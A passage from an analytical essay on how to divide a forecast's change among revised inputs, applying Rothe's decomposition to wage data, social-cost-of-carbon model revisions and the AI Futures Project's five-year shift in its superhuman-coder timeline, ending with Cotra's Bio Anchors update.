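In the earlier example of two gaps that became uncertain, the median moved although no input's own median had changed. Rothe examines how the spreads of normally distributed variables and the correlations between them affect quantiles of their sum, such as the 90th percentile. Only the median is unaffected, because the sum's distribution is symmetric.

The same holds for a model that only multiplies and divides its inputs, provided the inputs are jointly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are jointly normal. For example, if the wait in such a model is a gap divided by a growth rate, the median wait is the ratio of the two medians, however wide or correlated the inputs are. But timeline models also add the durations of stages, and these durations usually have long upper tails.

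Take a milestone that requires two stages, each equally likely to last 2, 3 or 5 months. The forecaster becomes less certain and changes these to 1, 3 or 10 months, which leaves each stage's median at 3. The forecaster may also decide that the stages are fully correlated, so that both are short, both are middling or both are long. The median totals, in months, are:

| | Independent stages | Fully correlated stages |
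|---|---|---|
| Both narrow | 7 | 6 |
| One wide | 6 | 6 |
| Both wide | 11 | 6 |

If the stages are independent, widening one makes the median one month earlier, and then widening the other makes it five months later. Correlating the stages makes the median one month earlier if both are narrow and five months earlier if both are wide. These changes are abrupt because there are at most nine equally likely totals. The median would move more smoothly in a simulation with continuous inputs.

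Rothe proposes reporting such effects separately instead of dividing them among the characteristics. Each characteristic gets its direct contribution, which is a swap-in effect. A separate line gives the interactions between characteristics, and another gives the dependence effect, which is the effect of the change in how the characteristics go together. Rothe measures the dependence effect after all the individual distributions have changed, so its size still depends on a choice of order.

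Applied to men's hourly wages in the United States between 1983–85 and 2003–05, the method gives these figures, which are roughly percentages:

| Cause | Median wage | Mean wage |
|---|---|---|
| Wage structure | −6.35 | +0.88 |
| Education | +5.75 | +4.37 |
| Experience | +5.77 | +4.30 |
| Union coverage | −4.01 | −2.54 |
| Marriage, race and part-time work | −0.96 | −0.80 |
| Interactions | +0.39 | +0.36 |
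| Dependence | −0.64 | −0.34 |
| Total | −0.05 | +6.23 |

The median barely moved because large effects cancelled, so looking only at the total change might have missed them. The decline in union coverage lowered the median by much more than the mean, so dividing the change in the mean would have been a poor guide to the change in the median. Dependence had little effect on either. It mattered more for inequality, where it explained about 2.5 of the 8.6 points that composition added to the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

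A linear RIF regression can miss the effect of a change in the spread of the characteristics behind wages, because it uses only each characteristic's average. In one of Rothe's examples, wages become more unequal only because these characteristics become more varied, while their averages may stay the same. The regression attributes none of the change to the characteristics and puts all of it into the approximation error. The formula for small revisions doesn't have this weakness if the forecaster calculates F_new(m) from the model, since widening an input's distribution changes that probability directly.

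For a forecast, the change in spread should be attributed to the input the forecaster widened, even though that input's median stayed the same. If the forecaster also moved the input's centre, readers may want separate figures for the two changes, as in Lifland's May 2025 update, because they might accept the new best guess but not the wider range.

A change in the median is easy to confuse with a change in the spread when a forecaster states inputs as intervals. In Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps model, most gaps have lognormal distributions, so the median of each is the geometric mean of the ends of its 80% interval. Lifland's interval of 1 to 48 months for the cost and speed gap implies a median of 6.9 months. If a forecaster doubled the upper end to 96 months just to allow for a longer delay, the median would rise to 9.8 months. To change only the spread, the forecaster would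 also have to reduce the lower end to half a month.

A correlation belongs to no single input, so it should have its own line in the attribution. This requires a model in which the forecaster can change the correlation without changing any input's own distribution. Rothe separates the variables' dependence from their individual distributions with a copula, a function that describes how the variables' ranks are related, whatever their units or spread. A simulation can first draw a set of correlated percentiles and then convert each one into a value of its input. The forecaster can then widen an input by changing only its conversion, and revise the correlation by changing only how the percentiles are drawn.

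In the two-stage example, widening both stages and correlating them moves the median from 7 months to 6. Rothe's method would attribute −1 month to each stage, +6 to their interaction and −5 to dependence. The Shapley shares are +0.5 for each stage and −2 for the correlation. Both sets add up to −1, but Rothe's also shows that widening the two stages together has a far larger effect than widening either one alone. The forecaster should also publish the 11-month median for wide, independent stages, for readers who accept the wider ranges but doubt the correlation.

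## The social cost of carbon: a Monte Carlo estimate revised step by step

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Like a forecast date for an AI milestone, it comes from a long-range simulation with uncertain, interacting inputs. Modellers tend to revise several inputs at once, but some have published the estimate after each revision, so readers can check how much of the total change to attribute to each one.

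*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US government has used the social cost of carbon to assess more than 60 major regulations. The paper's mean estimate was $185 a tonne, 3.6 times the $51 the government was then using. The US Environmental Protection Agency later published an update, *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), to accompany a rule on emissions from oil and gas.

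Rennert and colleagues simulate the world to the year 2300 twice, once with some extra carbon dioxide in 2020 and once without. They then add up the extra damage per tonne:

social cost = Σ (discount factor for year t × extra damage in year t).

The discount factor converts future damage into today's money. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a dollar of damage in 100 years counts as 14 cents, and at 3% it counts as 5 cents. The reported figure is the mean of 10,000 runs of the calculation, each with randomly drawn values for economic growth, population, emissions, the climate's response and some of the damage estimates.

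### From 44 dollars to 185

The published steps start from a 2016 version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. All figures are in 2020 dollars.

| Version | Estimate | Change | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $44 | | |
| New climate model and projections, discount rate starting at 3% | $59 | +$15 | 11% |
| New damage estimates for farming, deaths, energy use and coasts | $80 | +$21 | 15% |
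| Discount rate starting at 2% | $185 | +$105 | 74% |

The steps divide the $141 rise from the DICE estimate. Readers of the headline comparison might instead want an explanation of the $134 rise from the government's $51, a figure that does not appear in this sequence.

The first step introduces a new climate model, new projections and a discount rate that depends on simulated economic growth, and it replaces a single run with the mean of thousands. The $15 could therefore be the sum of large effects that mostly cancel. A run with the new climate model and projections but DICE's original discounting would help to separate them. Without that run, the 74% covers only the part of the discounting change that came last.

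That last step also lowers the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, from 0.8% to 0.2%, and the number that determines how strongly growth raises the discount rate, from 1.57 to 1.24. Rennert and colleagues chose the two values together to match observed interest rates, so it makes sense to treat them as one input.

A separate table in the article gives the missing combination for the last two steps, an estimate of $152 with DICE's damages and the 2% rate. If discounting changes first, it adds $93 and damages add $33. If damages change first, they add $21 and discounting adds $105. The Shapley shares are $99 for discounting and $27 for damages. Discounting accounts for between two thirds and three quarters of the $141 in either order, so the main finding holds, although the contribution from damages is more than 50% larger when discounting changes first.

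### Why discounting and damages interact

Suppose an extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes $1,000 of damage in 100 years, and a modeller raises that figure to $1,500. The revision adds $26 to today's estimate at a 3% discount rate and $69 at 2%. If the damage came in 10 years instead, the same revision would add $372 at 3% and $410 at 2%. A lower discount rate increases the effect of revising damages, and by a much larger proportion when the damages are distant, as many are because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long.

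Rennert and colleagues ran their model with three sets of damage estimates and four starting discount rates. The third set comes from Howard and Sterner's literature review.

| Damage estimates | 3% | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $59 | $91 | $152 | $275 |
| New estimates by sector | $80 | $118 | $185 | $308 |
| Howard and Sterner | $80 | $123 | $205 | $370 |

Replacing DICE's damage function with Howard and Sterner's adds $21 to the estimate at a 3% discount rate and $95 at 1.5%, but it multiplies the estimate by about 1.35 at every rate. The factor is stable because both functions rise with the square of the temperature, so one is a scaled-up version of the other. A modeller who measured this revision in logarithms would therefore attribute almost the same effect to it whatever the order of the revisions.

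Logarithms work less well for the sector estimates because these multiply DICE's figure by 1.36 at a 3% discount rate but only 1.12 at 1.5%. In the sector estimates, damage from deaths and energy use rises linearly with temperature. This probably puts more of the total in the nearer, cooler decades, where discounting matters less.

At a 3% discount rate, the two newer sets of damages both give $80. A modeller who switched from one to the other before lowering the rate would conclude that the switch had no effect. The same switch made after lowering the rate to 1.5% would add $62.

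### What a mean makes easier

Because these estimates are means, the contributions of the four damage sectors add up to the total, whatever order they are taken in. At the 2% rate, deaths contribute $90, farming $84, energy use $9 and coastal damage $2, which makes $185. Percentiles don't add up like this. The 5th percentiles of the four sectors sum to $20, while the 5th percentile of the total is $44. For the 95th percentiles, the figures are $447 and $413. Medians generally don't add up either, as the wage studies found.

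A mean doesn't remove the interaction between discounting and damages, since every simulated run multiplies one by the other. It can, however, have a different interaction from the percentiles of the same runs:

| Statistic | DICE damages, 3% | Sector damages, 3% | DICE damages, 2% | Sector damages, 2% | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $8 | $12 | $20 | $44 | +$20 |
| Mean | $59 | $80 | $152 | $185 | +$12 |
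| 95th percentile | $149 | $197 | $390 | $413 | −$25 |

At the 95th percentile, the new damages add $48 with the higher discount rate and $23 with the lower one, the reverse of the pattern in the mean. Rennert and colleagues report means and ranges for these runs but not medians. Dividing the change in the median among the revisions would require four medians from simulations that have already been run, and these cannot safely be guessed from the means.

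### A cumulative revision of DICE

*Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (Hänsel, Drupp and Johansson, 2020) updates DICE one component at a time and keeps each change when making the next. It uses single values for the inputs instead of random draws. Its version of DICE calculates the emissions path that maximises welfare, so emissions change whenever an input does.

The researchers first updated the carbon cycle, which lowered the social cost of carbon from $37 to $31 under Nordhaus's discounting. They repeated every step with other views on discounting from a survey of 173 experts. Their "median expert view" uses the survey median for each of the two discounting parameters.

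| After updating | Nordhaus's discounting | Median expert view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon cycle | $31 | $158 | $127 |
| Temperature response | $31 | $130 | $99 |
| Damages | $90 | $317 | $227 |
| Other greenhouse gases | $83 | $253 | $170 |
| Earlier carbon removal | $81 | $199 | $118 |
| Limits on the speed of emission cuts | $82 | $208 | $126 |

From the second row to the last, every update has a larger effect with the experts' lower discounting. New damages add $187 instead of $59, and earlier carbon removal subtracts $54 instead of $2. Yet the net change from the first row to the last is almost the same in both columns (+$51 and +$50). Someone who saw only the first and last figures might well conclude that discounting and the other updates don't interact.

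The last column gives the credit for discounting if it is revised at that point in the sequence. The credit would be $127 just after the carbon cycle and $126 at the end, but between $99 and $227 in the middle. The credit for compute growth varied in the same way in the three-input example.

Hänsel and colleagues state their order clearly and observe that the estimate is sensitive to discounting wherever it enters the sequence. The table supports this, though the effect is more than twice as large in one position as in another. They didn't vary the order of the other updates when calculating the social cost. To measure how much the new damages add once carbon removal is available earlier, for example, they would need a run with every update except damages.

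They did test the new temperature response by itself, but measured its effect on temperature, not on the social cost. It lowers optimal warming in 2100 by about 0.3°C, whether applied alone or after the carbon cycle update. With Nordhaus's discounting it has no visible effect on the social cost, so whether the update mattered depends on which result a reader cares about.

### Two medians, two rankings

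Hänsel and colleagues also report a "median expert path", which is the median of 173 model runs, each using one expert's pair of discounting parameters. With all the updates, it is $119, compared with $208 for the median expert view. The two differ in the same way as a Monte Carlo median and a median-parameter run, although here the spread comes from disagreement among experts rather than one forecaster's uncertainty.

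The choice between them changes which revision looks more important. After the carbon cycle and temperature updates, the median path gives $49 with the old damages and $134 with the new ones. Both orders are therefore available for discounting and damages:

| Comparison | Discounting first | Discounting second | Damages first | Damages second | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rennert and colleagues, mean | +$93 | +$105 | +$21 | +$33 | $99 and $27 |
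| Hänsel and colleagues, median expert view | +$99 | +$227 | +$59 | +$187 | $163 and $123 |
| Hänsel and colleagues, median expert path | +$18 | +$44 | +$59 | +$85 | $31 and $72 |

Discounting has a larger share than damages with the median view, but less than half the share of damages with the median path. Hänsel and colleagues write that the discounting updates had the largest impact on the social cost, which fits only the median-view result. An attribution based on median-parameter runs could mislead a reader of an AI forecast in the same way if the published forecast was a Monte Carlo median.

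Howard and Sterner's review also has a much larger effect here than in the work of Rennert and colleagues, because the two teams took different equations from it. Hänsel and colleagues chose one that puts the loss from 3°C of warming at 6.7% of world output, compared with 2.1% in DICE. Both revisions could be described as "updated damages to Howard and Sterner", but the one by Hänsel and colleagues roughly tripled the estimate with Nordhaus's discounting, while the one by Rennert and colleagues raised theirs by about a third.

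The loss at 3°C rises by a factor of 3.2, but the social cost rises by a factor of only 2.9 with Nordhaus's discounting and 2.4 with the median view. Optimal emissions are lower when damages are higher, and an extra tonne does less harm in a cooler world. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, from 2025, uses a version of DICE that builds on this one but fixes the temperature target in advance. That should remove much of emissions' response to damages, so scaling up damages should raise the social cost by closer to the same multiple at every discount rate.

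### DICE-2023 and the missing run

Nordhaus published his own revision in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024). The paper puts the social cost of carbon at $66 under current policies and $50 under the best policy, in 2019 dollars. The $66 estimate is a little over $20 above the $44 that Rennert and colleagues obtained from the 2016 version.

The main article doesn't divide this rise into steps, so there is no order of revisions to report. Barrage and Nordhaus changed the carbon cycle, the damages, the treatment of other greenhouse gases, the cost of cutting emissions and the discounting, which now allows for uncertain growth and for the riskiness of climate investments. They attribute "a large increase" in the social cost to the new damages but don't say how large. Even the size of the revision to this input is unclear. They describe the damage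 coefficient as almost twice the old one, but their loss of 3.1% of output at 3°C is only about 50% larger than the 2.1% that Hänsel and colleagues report for the 2016 version.

The article reports changes to the new model, made one at a time. Starting from the best-policy estimate of $50, using damages based on Howard and Sterner raises the estimate to $124, while using a constant discount rate of 2% instead raises it to $176. These are swap-in effects of $74 and $126. The article has no run with both changes, so neither effect can be compared with its value when the other change is made first.

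The other two studies give a rough idea of what that run might produce. If the effects of the two changes added, the result would be $250, and if they multiplied, it would be about $436. In the study by Rennert and colleagues, the actual figure of $185 lies between the sum of $173 and the product of $206. In the study by Hänsel and colleagues, the figure for the median expert view is $317, between the sum of $189 and the product of $377. If DICE-2023 follows the same pattern, discounting would account for between $126 and $312 when it changes second, and only the missing run could narrow that range.

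The discount rate also explains most of the gap between the two teams' headline estimates. Barrage and Nordhaus use a rate that starts at 4.5% and then declines. With a constant 2% rate, their estimate is $176, close to the $185 of Rennert and colleagues, even though the two models differ in their climate equations, damages and projections. Those differences could still be large, because some of them may cancel.

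## From the AI 2027 model to the AI Futures Model: a five-year shift divided into four parts

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. The new model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive about five years later than the old model had. The project divided this delay into four parts and gave the size of each, which Barrage and Nordhaus had not done for their changes to DICE.

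Lifland had already corrected the old model in between. With Lifland's parameters, the dates for the superhuman coder were:

| Version | Monte Carlo median | Median-parameter run |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, time horizon model | August 2027 | January 2027 with faster-than-exponential growth, September 2028 with exponential growth |
| May 2025, after seven changes | February 2029 | |
| The same model with later corrections | November 2029 | |
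| December 2025, AI Futures Model | about five years after April's | December 2031 |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the new model, breaks down the shift from January 2027 to December 2031 between the results of two median-parameter runs. Some of the changes behind that shift date from May, and Lifland had already published their sizes.

### The May corrections

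Peter Johnson, who had examined the April model, suggested or inspired all seven changes. Lifland and Jurkovic's appendix gives the effect of each on the Monte Carlo medians of both their models, in months:

| Change | Time horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | +13 | +8 |
| Chance of faster-than-exponential growth rises with the time horizon | +5 | −1 |
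| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
| That share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in research labour | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of growth in compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings get shorter | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | +21 | +13 |
| Actual shift | +18 | +15 |

The largest change corrected an assumption the modellers had not noticed. In April's version, if AI made software research twice as fast, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the May version, each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress, so a constant speedup has a shrinking effect on the growth rate.

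Revising the assumption about faster-than-exponential growth had opposite effects in the two models. In April, Lifland had given such growth a 45% chance in both, although the time horizon model starts from a much shorter horizon. In May, the chance in the time horizon model started at 25% and rose as the horizon grew.

The two zeros are a clue to the unstated baseline. Slower growth in 2028 or 2029 can't affect a median of August 2027, but it can affect a later one. If the new forecasts mainly lowered growth in those years, swapping them into April's version would change its median by zero months. Swapping them in after the other changes, with the median already in 2029, might have added several months.

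### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the April model. The team replied late that year in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, disagreeing with most of the criticisms but accepting that the code miscalculated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived.

Lifland's median estimates put this speedup at 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the milestone. Lifland had meant (speedup − 1) to grow by a constant factor in between, but the code made the speedup itself grow that way. Halfway to the milestone, the code therefore used a speedup of √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 instead of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Software accounted for half of AI progress in the model, so overall progress at that point ran at about 2.0 times its 2024 rate instead of 1.4 times. titotal had noticed that extending the same curve into the past gave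 speedups below 1, which would mean that early AI systems had slowed researchers down.

Correcting this bug alone moves April's median nine months later. A simplified version of the model, with every input at its central value, shows how much the effect depends on the growth pattern. Let D be the wait if AI never sped up research, x the fraction of the way to the milestone, and u(x) the speedup at that point. The wait is then

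D × ∫₀¹ 2 / (1 + u(x)) dx,

which comes to 0.52 × D with the bug and 0.65 × D without it. D is 41 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and 77 months if doublings stay constant, including four months for becoming fast and cheap enough. Subtracting the 1.2-month lead of companies' internal systems gives these waits, in months:

| | With the bug | Corrected | Effect of the correction |
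|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Constant doublings | 39 | 49 | +10 |

With the bug, the waits counted from April 2025 end in December 2026 and July 2028, close to the project's published dates of January 2027 and September 2028. Fixing the bug lengthens both waits by about a quarter, which moves the date by twice as many months in the slower case.

According to the team, Johnson's suggestions, titotal's correction and a few small fixes of its own together moved the forecast by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029. The May changes account for 18 months and correcting the bug alone accounts for nine, exactly the total. If the bug fix is all that separates the last two versions of the old model, these figures show no interaction between the changes. That would be slightly surprising, because diminishing returns reduce the delay from a lower speedup, while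 a longer wait makes any percentage delay longer in months. These effects may have offset each other, or simulation noise may hide the interaction.

Another of titotal's points concerns the risks of swapping one input alone. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

t + td + td² + … = t / (1 − d) months.

With t = 4.5 and d = 0.9, this is 45 months. Today's time horizon isn't in the formula, so the modeled horizon would become infinite on the same date whether it started at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

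The team replied that a forecaster who changes the starting horizon should change the first doubling time too, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. Under April's central values and without AI speedups, the time horizon takes 37 months to grow from 15 minutes to ten years. Raising the starting horizon to an hour shortens this by only two months if the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, but by almost nine if it takes 3.6 months, the model's own figure for a one-hour horizon. A forecaster could describe either revision as "We updated the current time horizon."

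### The December split

The AI Futures Project gives these sizes for the four parts:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameter estimates | about 1 year |
| Less effect from AI research automation before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and research labour | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to software progress | about 1 year |

The parameter updates mostly concern the growth of time horizons. Of the year they account for, 0.6 years come from horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than April's median parameters predicted. This is the only part of the five-year shift that the post explicitly ties to new measurements. It depends on the choice of success rate, since the project notes that the estimate ignores a good result for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success.

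The post doesn't give sizes for the other parameter updates, but some of the values are public. Lifland set d at 0.9 in April and used a median of 0.92 for the new model. Lifland's central estimate of the required time horizon was ten years for the superhuman coder in April and 125 years for the automated coder in December. In April's formula without AI speedups, the new d alone adds five months, the longer requirement alone adds three, and both together add nine. Before rounding, the combined effect is about a month more than the sum of the separate effects, so even this first part of the split contains an interaction.

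The two years for research automation cover both diminishing returns and lower speedups on the way to the superhuman coder, and the post doesn't divide the two years between them. It attributes about half of the reduction in speedups to the interpolation bug and the rest to a less optimistic method of estimating them.

In *50* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explained the slower growth of inputs. Companies can't keep raising their investment and chip purchases at the recent rate for many more years. They also can't keep expanding their research staff as fast as Anthropic has, a rate Lifland guessed was about threefold.

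The last part concerns the computing power that researchers need to run experiments. The April model counted only labour as an input to software research, so AI that wrote code faster sped up the whole process. In the new model, a shortage of computing power can slow research however quickly AI writes code.

### What the four sizes leave open

The post doesn't state an order of substitution or list a term for interactions or a residual. It refers readers to supplementary materials for more about the changes and their effects. The four sizes add up to five years, close to the actual shift of four years and eleven months, but this match proves little. If each size is rounded to the nearest year, the unrounded sizes could add up to anything from three to seven years. The same list could therefore come from a sequence of substitutions or from swap-in effects that leave a residual of more than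 a year.

The one year attributed to slower compute and labour growth almost certainly depends on the order in which the revisions are applied. Suppose the rate of progress halves three years from now. A milestone that needs two more years of progress at today's rate arrives on time, while one that needs five arrives two years late. The AI Futures Project told a reader that compute and labour growth in the model slows over time. April's median-parameter run reached the superhuman coder milestone in January 2027, too early for a later slowdown to delay it.

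Revising these growth forecasts first would therefore have had little effect, unless the new figures also lowered growth in 2025 and 2026. The whole year attributed to them suggests that other revisions had already moved the milestone towards 2030. Those revisions would get more credit if they came last, because each would then push the milestone further into the years of slow growth.

The split also covers only median-parameter runs. The project reports that the median of the full distribution moved by five years too, but the same four parts may not explain that shift, because median-parameter runs don't capture the effect of added uncertainty.

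A larger omission is the rise in the probability of faster-than-exponential growth, which Lifland told AXRP was 45% in April's model and is about 90% in the new one. None of the four parts includes this change because the project compared two runs that both have this kind of growth. In the Monte Carlo forecast, the change should make the median earlier. If it does, the other changes together must have delayed the median by more than five years.

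However, the two percentages aren't quite comparable. The April model fixed the reduction in length from one doubling to the next at 10%. The new model draws it from a wide range, and Lifland notes that it may be only 1% in some runs, which barely differs from exponential growth over the number of doublings needed.

The post also reports that the new model gives a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before August 2027, the median date in April's forecast. The chance of arrival by then therefore fell by 41 percentage points, from 50%. Dividing those 41 points among the revisions would have shown which of them made an early arrival less likely. Anyone preparing for an early arrival would need to know this, and it can't be learned from dividing a median-parameter shift.

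### Other baselines

The project chose April's faster-than-exponential run as its baseline because the new model's median parameters also give faster-than-exponential growth. This comparison is sensible, but April's model gave exponential and faster-than-exponential growth the same probability, 45%. Measured from the exponential run, which reached the superhuman coder in September 2028, the shift is only 3.25 years. The four published parts add up to five years, so at least some of them would have to be smaller, or the change in growth pattern would have to be listed as a separate, negative part.

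A reader who had followed the updates might prefer to start from May. Assuming that the December median was exactly five years after April's, the possible baselines compare as follows:

| Baseline | Monte Carlo median | Shift left to explain | Automation changes still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| April version | August 2027 | 5 years | diminishing returns, bug fix, new estimates of speedups |
| April version with only the bug fixed | May 2028 | 4.25 years | diminishing returns, new estimates of speedups |
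| May version | February 2029 | 3.5 years | bug fix, new estimates of speedups |
| Version with all corrections | November 2029 | 2.75 years | new estimates of speedups |

The automation part would shrink most with a later baseline. Diminishing returns added 13 months in May and the bug fix added nine, together nearly as much as the two years the December post credits to automation. If those sizes carried over, automation would account for about eleven months from the May baseline and about two months from the fully corrected one, going from the largest of the four parts to the smallest.

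The sizes may not carry over, because they describe Monte Carlo medians of the old model. The post also implies that the new speedup estimates lowered those medians by about as much as the bug fix did, and two months seems too little for that. But any baseline that already includes diminishing returns must attribute none of the shift to them, however large their effect was in April's model.

May's new forecasts of compute and labour growth would also drop out of the list, because they had not moved the time horizon model's median in May. They would still affect the credits. Once later revisions delayed the milestone, any slowdown in the May forecasts would delay it further, and that extra delay would be credited to the later revisions.

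People who read *AI 2027* in April and nothing since would want the full five years explained. Someone who wants to know how far Lifland's opinions changed might instead use the bug-fixed model as the baseline, since Lifland never intended the higher speedups.

The summary in the first published version of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead et al., 2025) gave a delay of about three years, "mostly due to" lower speedups before full automation. In January 2026 the project corrected an error, which moved the new model's date back slightly. The summary now gives a delay of three to five years and attributes it only "in significant part" to lower speedups.

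The new wording fits the published split better, because two years is the largest part of a five-year shift but not most of it, though it would be most of a three-year shift. The range of three to five years could mislead readers, however, because it looks like a margin of error. The new run differs from one April run by 3.25 years and from the other by five years, so which end of the range applies depends on which April run the reader uses as the baseline.

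One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post reduced its four-part split to a single cause, attributing a shift from 2027 to 2031 to more conservative estimates of speedups before full automation. Kokotajlo replied that the shift was more like 2027 to 2029 with Kokotajlo's own parameters, which is about half the delay from the same new model. The published sizes of the four parts are based on Lifland's parameters, and someone who prefers Kokotajlo's can't simply halve each part.

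### Kokotajlo's swaps

Kokotajlo also reported how the new model's forecast shifts when some parameters change and the rest stay fixed. With Kokotajlo's usual settings, the automated coder arrives in 2029. Replacing faster-than-exponential growth with exponential growth delays it to 2034. Keeping exponential growth but shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to about four moves it to 2030.

| | Doubling time 5.5 months | Doubling time about 4 months |
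|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-exponential growth | 2029 | not given |
| Exponential growth | 2034 | 2030 |

If these two inputs did not interact, the shorter doubling time would save four years in both rows. The missing date would then be 2025, but no automated coder existed when Kokotajlo was writing on 30 December 2025. The dates are whole years, so the calculation could be off by a year or so. Even so, the shorter doubling time almost certainly saves less when growth is faster than exponential, because the wait is already much shorter.

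The missing run, which combines the shorter doubling time with faster-than-exponential growth, might give a date near the end of 2027. This estimate takes each date as the middle of its year and assumes that the shorter doubling time cuts the wait by the same proportion under both growth patterns. The shorter doubling time would then bring the forecast forward by 1.6 years with faster-than-exponential growth and by four years with exponential growth. Switching to exponential growth would delay the forecast by five years with the longer doubling time and by 2.6 years with the shorter one. If both changes together moved the forecast from 2029 to 2030, the Shapley shares would be +3.8 years for the growth pattern and −2.8 years for the doubling time. Running the model with the missing combination would replace this guess with a calculated date.

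Kokotajlo doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed in such a swap, particularly the time horizon an automated coder needs. On his preferred definition, an AI has a horizon of one month if people are better off using it for coding tasks much shorter than a month and hiring a human for much longer ones. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length then has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. A model that assumes exponential growth therefore needs a different definition of the horizon, and the old horizon requirement may no longer make sense under it.

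The growth pattern and the required horizon may therefore have to count as a single input, like the switch from 80% to 50% success discussed earlier. A forecaster could revise them together by choosing a required horizon for each growth pattern in advance. This would change the five-year delay, perhaps by a lot, because a lower requirement would make the exponential run's date earlier.

The growth pattern also seems to matter more in the new model than in the old one. In April's median-parameter runs, exponential growth delayed the superhuman coder by 20 months. In the simplified calculation above, the delay is 19 months with the bug and 24 without it, so weaker AI speedups increase the effect of the growth pattern. Kokotajlo's five years are three times April's figure, although the two figures also use different forecasters' parameters and different milestones.

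This interaction affects how the 3.25-year shift from April's exponential run divides between the switch to faster growth and all the other changes. If the switch comes first, it moves the median 1.7 years earlier, and the other changes move it 4.9 years later. If the growth pattern also makes a five-year difference with Lifland's parameters in the new model, a switch that came last would move the median five years earlier, and the other changes would move it 8.25 years later. The published split would then understate the effect of the other changes for someone who started from exponential growth.

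### Swapping a model's structure

Three of the five years in the December split come from changes to the model's structure, if research automation and experiment compute both count as structural. A forecaster can make such changes one at a time, as the team did when it corrected only the interpolation bug in April's code.

Swapping an input between models is easiest when the old and new equations use the same inputs and calculate the same quantity. Both models use a figure for how much AI speeds up software research at each level of effective compute. A forecaster could copy the new model's speedups into the old one to get a swap-in effect, and copy the old model's speedups into the new one to get a swap-out effect. Diminishing returns are also easy to swap, since Lifland added them to the old model in May.

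The effect of experiment compute is harder to isolate because the April model has no parameter for it. A more practical approach is to start from the December model, where the forecaster can make labour the only input to software research again and see how much earlier the superhuman coder arrives. The model's website has switches that turn off some of its features for such comparisons.

Even then, the other parameters may need to change. Suppose software efficiency has doubled every year and research labour every two years. If labour is the only input, each doubling of labour has produced two doublings of efficiency. If experiment compute also counts, and the combined input has doubled every year, each doubling of the combined input has produced only one. A hybrid model that adds experiment compute but keeps the old figure of two would imply that efficiency had doubled every six months instead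 of every year.

The forecaster can fix the hybrid by re-estimating the returns to research, but this adds a parameter update to a swap that was supposed to be purely structural. The December split lists parameter updates and experiment compute separately, so the forecaster has to decide which of them to count the new estimate under. Counting it under experiment compute makes sense if that change made the new estimate necessary.

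Some structural changes alter what a parameter does. In the April model, time horizon growth directly determined how long the wait would be. In the December model, the time horizon is used only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and other equations then determine when companies will reach that level. The time horizon growth parameters appear in both models, but the same values can have a different effect in the new one.

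Sometimes the program can't run with only one of two changes. The forecaster could then write an intermediate model, but there may be several reasonable ways to do it, each with its own median. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, so a hybrid with the April model would require many decisions about which values to keep. If those decisions noticeably affect the result, it is better to report one combined effect, because any division would mostly reflect how the forecaster built the hybrid.

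## Timeline revisions explained by reasons without sizes

The AI Futures Project at least gave a size for each of the four parts of its December split. Most updates to AI timelines give only a total shift and a list of reasons, so readers have to work out how much each reason contributed.

### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it was the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s. In 2022 Cotra moved the median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to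 35%.

Cotra listed the reasons for an earlier date roughly in order of importance, followed by weaker ones for a later date:

| Reason | Direction | Number attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be transformative enough | earlier | |
| The first such AI may not need to learn new skills efficiently | earlier | |
| Scaled-up language models might suffice | earlier | about 1 second of experience per training example, compared with an average of 32 in the old short-task scenario |
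| Investment and AI itself speed up research | earlier | |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | earlier | 80% confidence beforehand |
| Some benchmarks fell faster than forecasters expected | earlier | |
| Computation was already cheaper in 2020 than assumed | earlier | nearly tenfold |
| Large models need more training data | later | data grows with N, not N^0.8, for N parameters |
| Language models had few valuable commercial uses | later | |

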